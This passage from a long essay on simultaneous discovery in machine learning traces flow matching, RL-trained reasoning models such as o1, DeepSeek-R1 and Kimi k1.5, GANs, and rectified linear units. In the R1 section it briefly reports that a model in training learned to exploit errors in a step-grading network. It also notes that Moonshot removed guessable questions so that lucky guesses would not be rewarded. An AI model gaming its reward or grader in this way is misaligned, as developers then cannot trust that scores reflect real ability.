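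The solution is short. Draw some noise x₀, a data example x₁ and a time t between 0 and 1, and find the point that far along the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

A point moving along this line has velocity x₁ − x₀. Train the network v to predict that velocity from the position and time alone, by minimizing

(v(xₜ, t) − (x₁ − x₀))²

This needs no simulation.

Suppose the data are the numbers −2 and 2, equally common, and the noise comes from the standard bell curve. A line from noise at −1 to data at 2 passes through 0.5 at the halfway time with velocity 3. A line from noise at 3 to data at −2 passes through the same point at the same time with velocity −5. The network's inputs, position and time, are the same for both lines, so it learns the average velocity, weighted by how often each line occurs. Noise near −1 is about 55 times as common as noise near 3, so the learned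 velocity is about 2.86, and the flow moves the point towards 2. The finished flow takes all positive noise to 2 and all negative noise to −2, which gives the right mixture.

All three groups proved that training on individual lines produces the correct average velocity. Vincent had used the same idea for scores in 2011, and the flow matching paper cites his work as an inspiration.

*Flow Straight and Fast* (Liu, Gong and Liu, 2022) came first, on 7 September, from the University of Texas. Liu and colleagues called their method rectified flow and added a way to straighten its paths. In the example above, a point that starts at 0.5 first moves towards zero and only later turns towards 2, even though every training line was straight. To straighten the path, the researchers pair each noise value with the value the flow took it to and train again. The new lines no longer cross, so the point can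 go from 0.5 to 2 in a single step. With this extra training, their method made better small images in one step than earlier one-step flow and diffusion models did.

Michael Albergo and Eric Vanden-Eijnden of New York University followed on 30 September with *Building Normalizing Flows with Stochastic Interpolants* (Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden, 2022). Their theory allowed almost any smooth path between noise and data, and their main example used a curved one:

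xₜ = cos(πt/2) x₀ + sin(πt/2) x₁

On 6 October a group at Meta and the Weizmann Institute posted *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022). Their method included the paths of existing diffusion models as special cases, and they recommended straight paths almost identical to the Texas group's. Lipman and colleagues compared several training methods on the same network, using 64-by-64-pixel images from ImageNet. They measured quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, so lower is better. Standard diffusion training gave an FID of 17.36 and needed 264 runs of the network per image, while flow matching with straight paths gave 14.45 and needed 138.

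Lipman's group describes the other two papers as concurrent, and Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden call theirs and the others "co-incident". The Texas paper had been public for three weeks when the New York paper appeared, so neither group could have missed it for long. But they probably didn't need it, because both had been close to the idea for some time. Yaron Lipman had co-written papers in 2021 and July 2022 that trained flows without simulation, though one method used integrals that were hard to estimate and the other had biased gradients. Vanden-Eijnden had worked on transforming one probability distribution into another since at least 2010.

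Albergo and Vanden-Eijnden also cite Lipman's two earlier papers as attempts at the same goal. All three groups built on diffusion models and on the flows that Ricky Chen, a member of Lipman's group, had introduced in 2018. Stefano Peluchetti had come even closer in 2021 with a theorem about diffusion. Lipman and colleagues point out that one of their two main results also follows from that theorem.

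Later papers have credited the groups unevenly. *Flow Matching Guide and Code* (2024) cites all three papers together, but *Generalization Bounds for Flow-matching Generative Models for Intrinsically Low-dimensional Data* (2026) attributes the key observation about training to Lipman's group. Anyone counting discoverers from citations like the second would record only one group.

### Did deadlines cause the short gaps?

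Machine learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which have fixed deadlines, and many post their papers on arXiv around the day they submit them. The three sets of papers appeared close to submission deadlines for the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR).

| Method | First posted | ICLR deadline | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 20 December 2013 and 16 January 2014 | late December 2013 | ICLR for Kingma and Welling, ICML for Rezende and colleagues |
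| Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax | 2 and 3 November 2016 | early November 2016 | ICLR for both |
| Flow matching | 7 September, 30 September and 6 October 2022 | late September 2022 | ICLR for all three |

The deadline almost certainly explains why Concrete and Gumbel-Softmax appeared a day apart. If each group had posted on a random day between January 2014 and November 2016, there would have been about a 0.3% chance of them posting within a day of each other. One group could have had the idea in the spring and the other in September, and they would still have published at about the same time.

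Deadlines explain less about the timing of the variational autoencoder papers. Kingma and Welling had a strong reason to post in December, since all submissions to that year's ICLR were on arXiv, according to the University of Amsterdam's record of *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*. But Rezende and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which had its own deadline. The ICLR deadline probably set the timing of the New York and Meta papers on flow matching, but the Texas group posted about three weeks before it.

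The field has several large conferences a year, so a group with a finished result seldom waits long for the next one. Deadlines can therefore shorten the gap between two papers from a few months to a few days, but they can't explain why two groups solved a problem in the same year when it had been open for three years.

Multiple discoveries may be easier to see when groups finish their papers in private and release them together, because nobody has time to read a rival's solution and give up. If Jang's group had seen the Concrete paper in June 2016, it might have dropped the project, and the idea would now have only one known discoverer.

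### Several finders for the next step

If Kingma and Welling had never started their project, the field would still have had the variational autoencoder a month later. The same is true of the people who first found the other two methods. Even allowing for deadlines, their absence would probably have delayed each method by less than a year, which is strong evidence against the genius view for ideas of this kind.

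Many people already knew the problem these methods solved, the previous step was public, and the solution took a few lines of algebra that a small group could test with existing hardware and software. Under those conditions, it seems fair to expect several groups to find it. That expectation is weaker for the earlier steps these methods built on, such as diffusion itself.

These cases also don't show that the next step comes quickly. The softmax version of the Gumbel-Max trick came almost three years after the variational autoencoder, and flow matching came nearly two years after the unified account of diffusion in November 2020. A forecaster at the end of 2020 could reasonably have predicted that somebody would find a simpler and faster relative of diffusion, and that losing any one group would hardly matter. Predicting the year would have been much harder, because Peluchetti and Lipman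 were already close to the answer in 2021.

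## Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning, 2024 to 2025

The groups that found flow matching published it in full. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before answering, but described its training only in general terms. On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI each presented a model with mathematical ability similar to o1's and explained how they had trained it.

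The two Chinese groups probably worked independently of each other, but neither was independent of OpenAI, which had publicly announced that the approach worked. Knowing this made the method easier to find, even though OpenAI had kept it secret.

### Asking for the steps

Reasoning models grew out of the discovery that language models do better at arithmetic and logic if they write out their working before they answer. Several people noticed this between 2020 and 2022. In July 2020, within weeks of OpenAI opening GPT-3 to outsiders, players of the text game AI Dungeon found that a character could solve arithmetic problems if they asked it to explain each step. In a February 2021 paper on writing prompts, Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell recommended splitting problems into steps. That November, Maxwell Nye and colleagues, mostly at Google, described training models to write intermediate results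 on a "scratchpad".

In January 2022 Jason Wei and others at Google showed that a few worked examples in the prompt were enough to get a large language model to reason step by step, and called the technique chain-of-thought prompting. Four months later, Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got much of the benefit without examples by adding the words "Let's think step by step" to the prompt.

The players and Nye's group probably found the idea separately, but the five discoveries were not all independent. Wei's group knew Nye's work, Kojima's group built on Wei's, and Reynolds and McDonell could have seen the players' examples online.

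This is one of the better cases for the view that ideas follow their inputs. Teachers have long told pupils to show their working, so nobody had to invent the idea. The missing input was a model good enough to benefit from it. Guo, Yang and colleagues' *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the paper on DeepSeek's reasoning model, cites work showing that the technique helps more as models get larger. Once GPT-3 was available, people playing a game discovered the technique almost immediately.

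### Learning from right and wrong answers

Prompting does not change a model's weights. The next step was to train the model to write better chains of thought through reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error from a reward.

A language model picks each word at random from probabilities its network computes, so it can write many different solutions to the same problem. A program checks each solution's final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training then changes the weights to make the successful solutions more likely and the failed ones less likely. Nobody has to write a worked solution or mark the individual steps.

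DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once. The rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43. The correct attempt scores 1.73, and each wrong one scores −0.58. Training makes every word of the correct attempt more likely, in proportion to its score, and every word of the wrong attempts less likely. If three of the four attempts were right, each correct one would score only 0.58, so a rare success influences the model more than a routine one. The full algorithm also limits how much the model can change in one step.

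If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem, as Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed DeepSeek's paper for *Nature*, explains in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*. The method therefore needs a model that already gets the answer right occasionally.

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi k1.5* (2025), also subtracts the average reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the scores in the first example would be 0.75 and −0.25. The two companies limited the size of each step differently, but the central computation and its purpose were the same, so the two methods count as one idea under the rule used for the earlier cases.

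### From o1 to R1

The usual test of these models is the AIME, a competition for strong American high school mathematics students. OpenAI reported in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that o1 solved 74% of the 2024 problems on average, against 12% for GPT-4o, its ordinary model. Accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to think about each problem.

In November 2024, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, published an open version of the training method in *Tulu 3* (2024) and named it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Companies already used reinforcement learning to make chatbots more helpful, with a second network predicting which answers people would prefer. *Tulu 3* replaced that network with a program that checks the answer. The paper credited earlier work that had done this for mathematics alone, and described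 the principle as common in reinforcement learning. It reported gains on targeted tests such as GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but they were much smaller than the jump from GPT-4o to o1.

DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model in the same month. According to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, the preview used a smaller base model than the full R1 released in January. A base model is a language model trained to predict text, with no further training to follow instructions or solve problems.

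The most informative experiment was R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning alone. Its researchers started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model with 671 billion weights, and gave it no worked examples of reasoning. They prompted it to write its reasoning before its answer, and rewarded it only for getting the answer right and following that format. Each training step used 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts over 10,400 steps.

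R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised it to 86.7%. Its solutions also grew much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although nobody had shown it how.

R1-Zero's solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through. To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of more readable examples, then alternated reinforcement learning with ordinary training. R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, against 79.2% for o1 in DeepSeek's comparison.

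Moonshot's k1.5 scored 77.5%. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained it on a small set of worked solutions to introduce habits such as planning and checking. Because scoring only the final answer gives a lucky guess full marks, Moonshot also removed multiple-choice questions and any question that a model could answer within eight tries without writing out its reasoning.

### How much OpenAI had given away

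Mark Chen, one of OpenAI's research leaders, congratulated DeepSeek on X in late January 2025. He wrote that DeepSeek's paper showed the company had independently found some of the core ideas that OpenAI had found while developing o1.

Chen knew how OpenAI had trained o1, so he could judge whether the ideas matched. Hardly anyone outside the company could check, because OpenAI had not published the method. Chen was less able to judge whether DeepSeek had found the ideas independently, since he could not know what its researchers had read or heard. "Independently" can reasonably mean that nobody told them the method, but not that they had learned nothing from OpenAI.

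OpenAI revealed a good deal about o1 in its announcement. It named reinforcement learning on the chain of thought as the source of o1's ability and described how o1 learned to correct its mistakes and change approach when stuck. *Kimi k1.5* cites OpenAI where it introduces reinforcement learning on chains of thought. Outsiders also collected clues from the company's posts and its researchers' earlier work, as Tong did in a set of public notes.

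Even without those clues, the news that o1 worked was valuable. Suppose a laboratory can try a method for $5 million, and success would be worth $20 million. If it thinks the method has a 10% chance of working, the expected return is $2 million, which is less than the cost. If a competitor's success raises that estimate to 80%, the expected return is $16 million. The laboratory has learned nothing about how to do the work, but it now has a good reason to start and to continue after the first few failures.

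OpenAI still kept important parts of the method secret. It hid o1's raw chains of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason. Outsiders could not tell whether o1 relied on a search through many partial solutions, as game-playing programs do, a second network that graded each step, or something simpler. On the day of the announcement, Jason Rute compared the approach to the combination of search and reinforcement learning that already worked for formal theorem proving. He was writing in *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (2024), a discussion among users of the proof-checking software Lean.

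DeepSeek tried two more complicated methods, grading each step with a network and searching over possible continuations, but dropped both. It found that the grading network was hard to train and that the model learned to exploit its errors. Search was difficult because a text can continue in far more ways than a game of chess. Moonshot used neither method and arrived at much the same simple design. Both companies also left out the network that many reinforcement learning systems use to predict how well a half-finished attempt will turn out.

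That agreement is reasonable evidence that the simple design was easy to reach by late 2024. The two reports appeared on the same day, according to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 5*, so neither group could have copied the other's published work. But o1's announcement influenced both groups, as did the published research on reinforcement learning that they used. The same lecture calls R1 a "surprisingly fast o1 replication", and Synthesis AI also describes it as a replication, which fits the evidence a little better than "independent discovery".

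But DeepSeek had been working in this direction before o1. Its researchers published GRPO in February 2024, in a paper on training models for mathematics. Guo and colleagues also describe a reinforcement learning experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small mathematical model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in August 2024. One sentence in their paper could mean either that they ran the experiment before o1 came out on 12 September, or only that Alibaba released the model before then. If they ran the experiment before o1 came out, DeepSeek had the main idea without OpenAI's help. The second reading seems more likely, because the experiment was meant to use a model that could not have seen o1's output.

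### The accusation of copying

Entrepreneur's *OpenAI Says AI Industry Disruptor DeepSeek May Have Copied Its Work* reports that in late January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* it had proof that DeepSeek had used its models for distillation. In distillation, one model learns by imitating another's answers, so OpenAI was suggesting that DeepSeek had taken something more concrete than an idea. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, spoke of "substantial evidence" in a television interview but gave no details, according to Fortune (2025). Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, instead credited DeepSeek with new ideas built on other people's published work.

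Researchers could distill o1. By the end of 2024, some outside OpenAI had trained a model on tens of thousands of solutions derived from o1, and it beat o1-preview, the early version of o1, on the AIME.

DeepSeek replied in documents that accompanied the peer-reviewed version of its paper, published in *Nature* on 17 September 2025. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though they accepted that the base model had probably absorbed some AI-generated text from the web. The paper states that some of the web pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek did not include such material on purpose.

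The Qwen2-Math experiment supports the reply. After about 10,000 training steps, the small model solved 22.3% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-following version of the same model. On the 2025 problems, which did not exist when Alibaba released the model, the scores were 18.1% and 4.6%. The base model's training data could have included text from older OpenAI models, but not from o1, so reinforcement learning can produce a large gain without o1's solutions.

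Lewis Tunstall, another of the *Nature* referees, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure R1 had no OpenAI examples in its training, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method made it fairly clear that DeepSeek would not have needed them. The question is hard to settle further because DeepSeek has not published its training data and neither OpenAI nor Sacks made the evidence public in January.

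The accusation matters less to a count of discoveries than it may seem. DeepSeek could have improved its model by copying o1's answers, but its researchers could not have learned from those answers which training algorithm to use or that they could do without search. They would still have had to work out R1-Zero's method, with the help of OpenAI's announcement and the published literature.

### Were stronger base models the missing input?

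The basic idea was older than o1. In 2022 Eric Zelikman and colleagues at Stanford had a model write out solutions, trained it on those that reached the right answer, and repeated the process. Like GRPO, this method relied on checking whether answers were correct, but it learned only from the successes. After training, their six-billion-weight model still solved only about a tenth of the problems in GSM8K. As late as January 2025, *Kimi k1.5* stated that no published work of this kind had produced competitive results.

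Kambhampati's point about failed attempts offers a simple explanation. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

R1-Zero started at 15.6% on the AIME. With 16 attempts per problem, it could have learned from 93% of the problems if all were equally hard. A model that succeeded once in a hundred attempts could have learned from about 15% of them, and a model that succeeded once in a thousand could have learned from under 2%. Real problems vary in difficulty, and researchers can start with easier ones, as Moonshot did, but a weak model still spends most of its computing time on attempts from which it learns nothing.

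DeepSeek's early failures fit this explanation. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, but they didn't improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. The same approach worked on models with 32 billion, 230 billion and 671 billion weights.

Qwen2-Math-7B improved a great deal with only 7 billion weights, so size was not the only factor. Alibaba had trained it specially for mathematics, and its guesses were probably better than those of DeepSeek's first small model. The input that made the improvement possible seems to have been a base model that was good enough at the task, which a company could get from more weights, better data or both.

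The costs are consistent with the view that ideas arrive when inputs allow. Scientific American puts the cost of training R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for its base model. Reinforcement learning was therefore about 5% of the total, and a company that already had a strong base model could try it cheaply. DeepSeek's figures leave out failed experiments and salaries, so finding the method cost more than the final training run.

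But strong base models can't fully explain the timing. In May 2024, four months before o1, DeepSeek published a model of about 230 billion weights, and its researchers later found that reinforcement learning worked on a model of that size. They also already had GRPO. This suggests that DeepSeek had the main ingredients by that spring, but it showed no comparable reasoning model until November. The company may have needed those months to collect problems and build software for training on very long answers, and it may also have needed OpenAI to show that the effort was worthwhile.

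The 130 days between o1 and R1 can't serve as an upper limit on how much later the method would have been found without o1, because the two discoveries weren't fully independent. The figure also leaves out the time between OpenAI's discovery and its announcement, which the company has not disclosed. Without o1, somebody would very probably still have found the method, because several groups were already rewarding models for correct answers and base models kept improving. But those groups could have taken another year or more to commit enough computing power to see a large effect.

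Later work can't show how long other groups would have taken to find R1's training method independently, because DeepSeek published it. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of the 2025 research on reinforcement learning for language models.

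## Ideas that had one finder or came later than they could have

Evidence against the inputs view is hard to collect because most ideas in machine learning become public as quickly as R1's training method did. An idea would count as evidence if it was feasible for years before anyone had it, as backpropagation was in the 1960s, or if nobody else was close to it when it appeared. An idea can meet only the first condition, for example if it has three independent finders but they are twenty years late.

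Generative adversarial networks (GANs) had several finders, although they are probably the field's most famous candidate for a discovery with only one, because Ian Goodfellow had the idea during an argument in a bar and got it working the same night. The rectified linear unit, a function that takes one line of code, is a good candidate for an idea that came late, and it is harder to reconcile with the claim that ideas arrive when inputs allow.

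### Arguing that nobody else was close

In 2024 the forum post *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* asked for discoveries that nobody else was close to making. Many commenters argued that the materials had been available but unused. René Laennec invented the stethoscope in 1816, inspired partly by children playing with sticks, although doctors had used sound in diagnosis for thousands of years. Hermann Ebbinghaus plotted how quickly people forget, using little more than flashcards and a metronome. These examples are good evidence that an idea came late, but not that nobody else was close to it. The commenter who suggested Ebbinghaus suspected that someone else would have done the same work before long.

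Another approach is to check whether earlier research came close to the idea. One contributor did this for logical induction, a method by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to logical statements, and judged that nobody else had been close. The contributor had at first assumed that the result couldn't be true in any interesting sense. If most experts assumed the same, few would have been looking for it.

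The most informative evidence in the thread is Anders Sandberg's near miss. He reportedly had all the components of a model of how alien civilizations spread years before Robin Hanson and others published it, but never thought of combining them. The story is second-hand, but a critic of the inputs view needs cases like it, in which a capable person had the inputs and didn't have the idea.

Rivals can also make a discovery look more inevitable than it was. David Hilbert and Gunnar Nordström came close to general relativity, but one contributor argues that this was because they were following Einstein's unfinished work, so there might have been no close rivals without him.

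Several ideas nominated in the discussion as having one discoverer turned out to have more. Someone proposed Bayes' theorem, a basic rule of probability, and then noted that Pierre-Simon Laplace had rediscovered it about thirty years later. The original poster had already removed several suggestions from AI-generated lists for the same reason. A discovery may appear to have had one finder only because few people have checked its history.

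### The contest between generator and discriminator

A GAN consists of two networks with opposite aims. The generator turns a list of random numbers z into an image G(z). The discriminator receives an image x, which may be real or generated, and outputs D(x), its estimate of the probability that the image is real. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, which they posted in June 2014, expressed the contest as a single number that the discriminator tries to raise and the generator tries to lower:

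V = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated images

If the discriminator gives every real image 0.9 and every generated one 0.2, V is log 0.9 + log 0.8, or about −0.33. If the generator improves until the discriminator can only guess, both probabilities become 0.5 and V falls to about −1.39. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator can't push V below this value against the best possible discriminator, and reaches it only when its images have the same probability distribution as the real ones.

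The generator is never given a real image. Backpropagation computes how each pixel of a generated image would have to change to fool the discriminator, and that signal is used to update the generator's weights. Early in training, the discriminator rejects nearly every generated image, and the signal almost disappears. If D(G(z)), the probability the discriminator assigns to a generated image being real, is 0.01, then the slope of log(1 − D) with respect to the discriminator's output before the sigmoid is only 0.01 in size. The researchers therefore trained the generator to increase log D instead, which has a slope of 0.99 at the same point.

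### One evening in Montreal

Ian Goodfellow's account of inventing generative adversarial networks (GANs) is more modest than MIT Technology Review's *The GANfather* (2018), which introduces him as "the man who's given machines the gift of imagination". In Le Random's *Ian Goodfellow on Inventing GANs* (2025), he recalls a going-away party in late May 2014, when he had nearly finished his doctorate and was writing a textbook. Some fellow students wanted to build an image generator and check its output by comparing its statistics with those of real photographs, starting with average brightness, then pairs of pixels, then triples. A thousand pixels make about 166 million triples, and Goodfellow told the students that no amount of clever programming would fit these into a GPU's memory. He suggested that a second network could learn which features to check.

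Goodfellow's friends objected that training one network was hard enough without training another inside it. He went home and combined code from an earlier project. He only had to write the part that sent the discriminator's learning signal back into the generator. Within about an hour, the system was producing recognizable handwritten digits.

He considers himself very lucky that the first run worked, because a new network often needs dozens of attempts to find suitable settings. A failed run might have sent him back to his textbook. But he says that everyone involved had worked on generative models for years and that the ideas were already "floating around in our heads". In insideHPC's *Heroes of Deep Learning* (2017), he describes looking for a method without the disadvantages of the existing ones. The idea came in one evening after years of preparation, so inputs and luck seem to explain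 it better than genius does.

### Earlier versions of the contest

Schmidhuber argues in *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)* (2019) that he published the principle behind generative adversarial networks (GANs) 24 years before GANs appeared. His curiosity system had one network that produced outputs, such as actions, and another that predicted their effects. The first tried to maximize the second's prediction error, while the second tried to minimize it. Schmidhuber describes a GAN as the case where the effect is 1 if an output belongs to a given set and 0 otherwise.

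The two systems share a game, but this recipe trains the second network only on generated photographs. These almost never match a real photograph exactly, so the effect would nearly always be 0, and the second network could succeed by predicting 0 every time. To train an image generator, the second network also needs real photographs. Someone who knew the 1990 work would have had to add them, and to think of using curiosity to make pictures.

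Schmidhuber's predictability minimization, from 1991, sets up a different contest. One network turns its input into a set of numbers, while others learn to predict each number from the rest. The first network is trained to make its numbers unpredictable, so they end up carrying separate pieces of information.

The reviews of the GAN paper, published on NIPS's *Generative Adversarial Nets* page, show that the referees disagreed about how new the idea was. One called it "seemingly novel". Another, whom Goodfellow later identified as Schmidhuber, asked whether it should be called "inverse PM", because predictability minimization turns data into independent numbers and a GAN turns independent random numbers into data. The comparison is fair, but the reversal is what makes a GAN useful for generating images. Goodfellow and colleagues also point out that competition provides the whole training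 signal in a GAN, while in predictability minimization it only supplements another task. If two methods count as the same idea only when someone who has one would gain little from the other, neither of Schmidhuber's systems is the same idea as a GAN.

Olli Niemitalo, who was not a neural network researcher and had no contacts in the field, came much closer. In a 2010 blog post, he proposed training one network to fill in missing parts of an image while another learned to tell the filled-in parts from originals. The first would try to get a high score from the second, and both would improve. He had described the same plan for sound in a 2006 online chat, according to a log he later posted. An expert told him that training two networks wasn't worth it, and Goodfellow's friends raised a similar objection in the bar.

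Niemitalo never built his system, and its generator took the surrounding image as input instead of random numbers. That difference is small, since researchers later built GANs of that type. His 2010 post describes the central idea of GANs in a form that would probably have worked, so the discovery dates to 2010, or to 2006 if one accepts the chat log.

In 2013 Wei Li, Melvin Gauci and Roderich Gross published a related method for working out the rules behind an animal's or robot's behaviour. They evolved a population of models that imitated the behaviour and a population of classifiers that tried to tell the imitations from the real thing. *Turing learning* (2016), a later paper on the method, describes GANs as "independently invented" but based on essentially the same idea. GANs use gradient descent instead of evolution, which is a large practical difference because evolving a network with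 millions of weights is much harder than training one by backpropagation.

The Montreal group certainly knew of one closely related method. Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010), in *Noise-contrastive estimation*, trained a model by having it distinguish real data from artificial noise. Goodfellow (2014), in *On distinguishability criteria for estimating generative models*, explains that this method and GANs use the same function for learning but train different parts. Noise-contrastive estimation keeps the source of fake data fixed and puts the model of the data inside the discriminator, whereas in a GAN the model is the source of fake data. Noise-contrastive estimation also requires calculating the probability that the model assigns to each example, which is impractical for many deep generative models.

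Michael Gutmann soon took a similar step. In *Likelihood-free inference via classification*, first posted in July 2014, Gutmann, Dutta and colleagues proposed adjusting a simulator until a classifier could no longer tell its output from real data. In one example, the real data were points centred on zero. The classifier was right every time when the simulated points were centred six units away, 58% of the time at half a unit, and no better than chance at zero. They used the method to study how bacterial infections spread in child care centres. Although their simulators had few adjustable parameters and they did not send the classifier's signal back through a generating network, they were working on nearly the same problem within weeks of the GAN paper.

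Goodfellow had probably not heard of Niemitalo or the robotics work. He and his co-authors admit that while developing GANs they didn't know about the variational autoencoder papers, which had been online for more than four months and were far more prominent in their field than either.

GANs are therefore a rediscovery, and not a good example of an idea with one finder. Goodfellow's group contributed the first version that worked on images and a theory of why it should work. A reasonable guess is that this would have taken a few years without him, since Gutmann's group lacked only a generating network and a way to train it through the classifier.

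GANs also don't seem to have come very late, although the computing was feasible earlier. Goodfellow's first run, which generated digits, took two minutes. Even if it used the full power of a good GPU, about four trillion operations a second, a desktop computer from 2005 could have done the same computation in under a week. But he had copied his settings from recent work on image recognition. His group's generators used rectified linear units, and the discriminator used maxout, a related unit that Goodfellow had introduced in 2013. The first run might well have failed with the sigmoid networks of 2005.

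### Rectified linear units

A rectified linear unit replaces any negative sum with zero:

f(s) = max(0, s)

Kunihiko Fukushima used the rectified linear function in 1969 in a layered network that picked out lines in images. He designed the weights by hand, so he didn't need to know how well such units would train. From 1986, anyone could have tried them with backpropagation, but most researchers used sigmoids or tanh, a similar S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. Rectified units came into use for deep networks only between about 2009 and 2011.

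Rectified linear units have a slope of exactly 1 for every positive sum, so an active unit passes the error signal back without shrinking it. The slope of tanh is 1 only when the sum is zero, and it falls to 0.42 when the sum is 1 and to 0.07 when the sum is 2. If ten tanh units in a row each have a sum of 1 and weights of 1, less than 0.02% of the signal gets through. Ten active rectified units with the same weights would pass on all of it. Rectified units also need less computation because they don't use exponentials.

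Xavier Glorot, Antoine Bordes and Yoshua Bengio compared tanh and rectified units in *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (2011), using networks with three hidden layers of 1,000 units each. At the time, many researchers believed that deep networks needed pre-training, in which each layer first learns to describe unlabelled data. On NORB, a set of photographs of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the tanh network got 19.3% of the test images wrong without pre-training and 17.7% with it. The network with the simpler rectified units did not need pre-training, getting 16.4% wrong without it and 16.5% with it.

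Widrow's all-or-nothing units failed because they had no usable slope anywhere. Rectified units have zero slope only for negative sums, so the units that are active for a given image still carry the signal. Glorot and his colleagues tested whether the hard zero did any harm by trying softplus, log(1 + eˢ), a smooth curve with nearly the same shape. Without pre-training, softplus did worse on all four of their image datasets.

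Researchers had learned in the 1980s that backpropagation needs smooth units, and the rectified linear unit, which has a corner and is flat for negative inputs, seemed to break that rule. Smooth neurons, which Widrow's generation had lacked, may have become a habit that contributed to the delay. There is little direct evidence for this, however, and pre-training also gave researchers a working alternative after 2006.

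A lack of computing power is a poor explanation for the delay. Training a network the size of Glorot's for a hundred passes through 50,000 handwritten digits takes about 84 trillion operations, or roughly a day on a desktop computer from 2005. Smaller tests were possible long before that. But the benefit was small on easy problems. Without pre-training, the rectified network got 1.43% of the handwritten digits wrong and the tanh network 1.57%, a difference of 14 images in 10,000. Someone could have tried the unit in the 1990s, seen a gain of that size and not pursued it.

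Careful starting weights have a similar history. If a unit has n inputs and random weights centred on zero, then

mean square of the sum = n × variance of the weights × mean square of the inputs

Initial weights with a variance of 1/n, where n is the number of inputs to a unit, keep the numbers about the same size from layer to layer, as long as the units respond roughly in proportion to their sums. With weights half as large, the numbers halve at every layer and are about a thousandth of their original size after ten. Yann LeCun and colleagues recommended this rule in 1998. In 2010 Glorot and Bengio adjusted it to keep the backward signal stable too, setting the variance to 2 divided by the total number of a layer's inputs and outputs. Deriving the rule takes a few lines of algebra and no hardware, yet a NIPS referee of the GAN paper listed good random initialization with GPUs and labelled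 data among the main reasons for the recent success of neural networks.

More computing power could partly replace both improvements. In 2010 Dan Ciresan and colleagues at Schmidhuber's laboratory trained a plain network with five hidden layers and 12 million weights, using tanh units, small random starting weights and no pre-training. They varied the training digits by distorting them slightly on every pass. The network misclassified only 35 of 10,000 test digits, a record at the time. Training took nearly five days on a GPU and would have taken about half a year on an ordinary processor, since the GPU was about forty times as fast. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Deep Learning*, describes this as part of a shift from pre-training to purely supervised learning that his laboratory drove between 2006 and 2011.

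Ciresan's result is good evidence for the inputs view, because deep networks became trainable once enough computing power was available, with or without the better unit. But it also makes the unit's delay look worse, because for twenty years researchers who were short of computing power overlooked a change that would have reduced how much they needed.

The change came from several groups within three years. In 2009 a group that included LeCun reported large gains from a related unit that takes absolute values. Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton used rectified linear units in 2010, and Glorot's paper followed in 2011. These groups knew one another's work, so they were not fully independent. The idea could have arrived up to two decades earlier, but someone who looked only at these three years would think it arrived just when the field was ready for it.

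### Were the singletons cut short?

Merton defended the inputs view by arguing that apparent singletons would have been multiples if publication had not stopped others from finishing the same work. An essay in the London Review of Books describes one of his more plausible arguments, that scientists worry so much about priority because they know someone else could get there first. Scientists are often well placed to judge this, but their worry is evidence about problems people are racing to solve and little evidence about ideas nobody is looking for. Goodfellow's friends, for example, thought a GAN wouldn't work and were not racing him to build one.

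In *Is Discovery Inevitable or Serendipitous?*, the philosopher of biology Telmo Pievani points out the more basic difficulty that we cannot disprove the claim that a discovery was "in the air", and that hindsight easily makes a chance discovery look inevitable. This difficulty applies to any idea that becomes widely known immediately, as the Transformer did.

Merton's defence can be tested when news of a discovery doesn't reach other potential finders, for example because the discoverer keeps the method secret. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek never revealed how he made his lenses, and according to one contributor to the forum thread, equally powerful microscopes did not become generally available until many years later. Distance can also keep news from spreading. Another contributor cites an article arguing that people worked out that the Earth is round only once, in Greece in the fourth century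 BC, and that the idea gained influence in China only about two thousand years later, through Western texts. If that history is right, Chinese astronomers had all that time to make the discovery themselves and did not.

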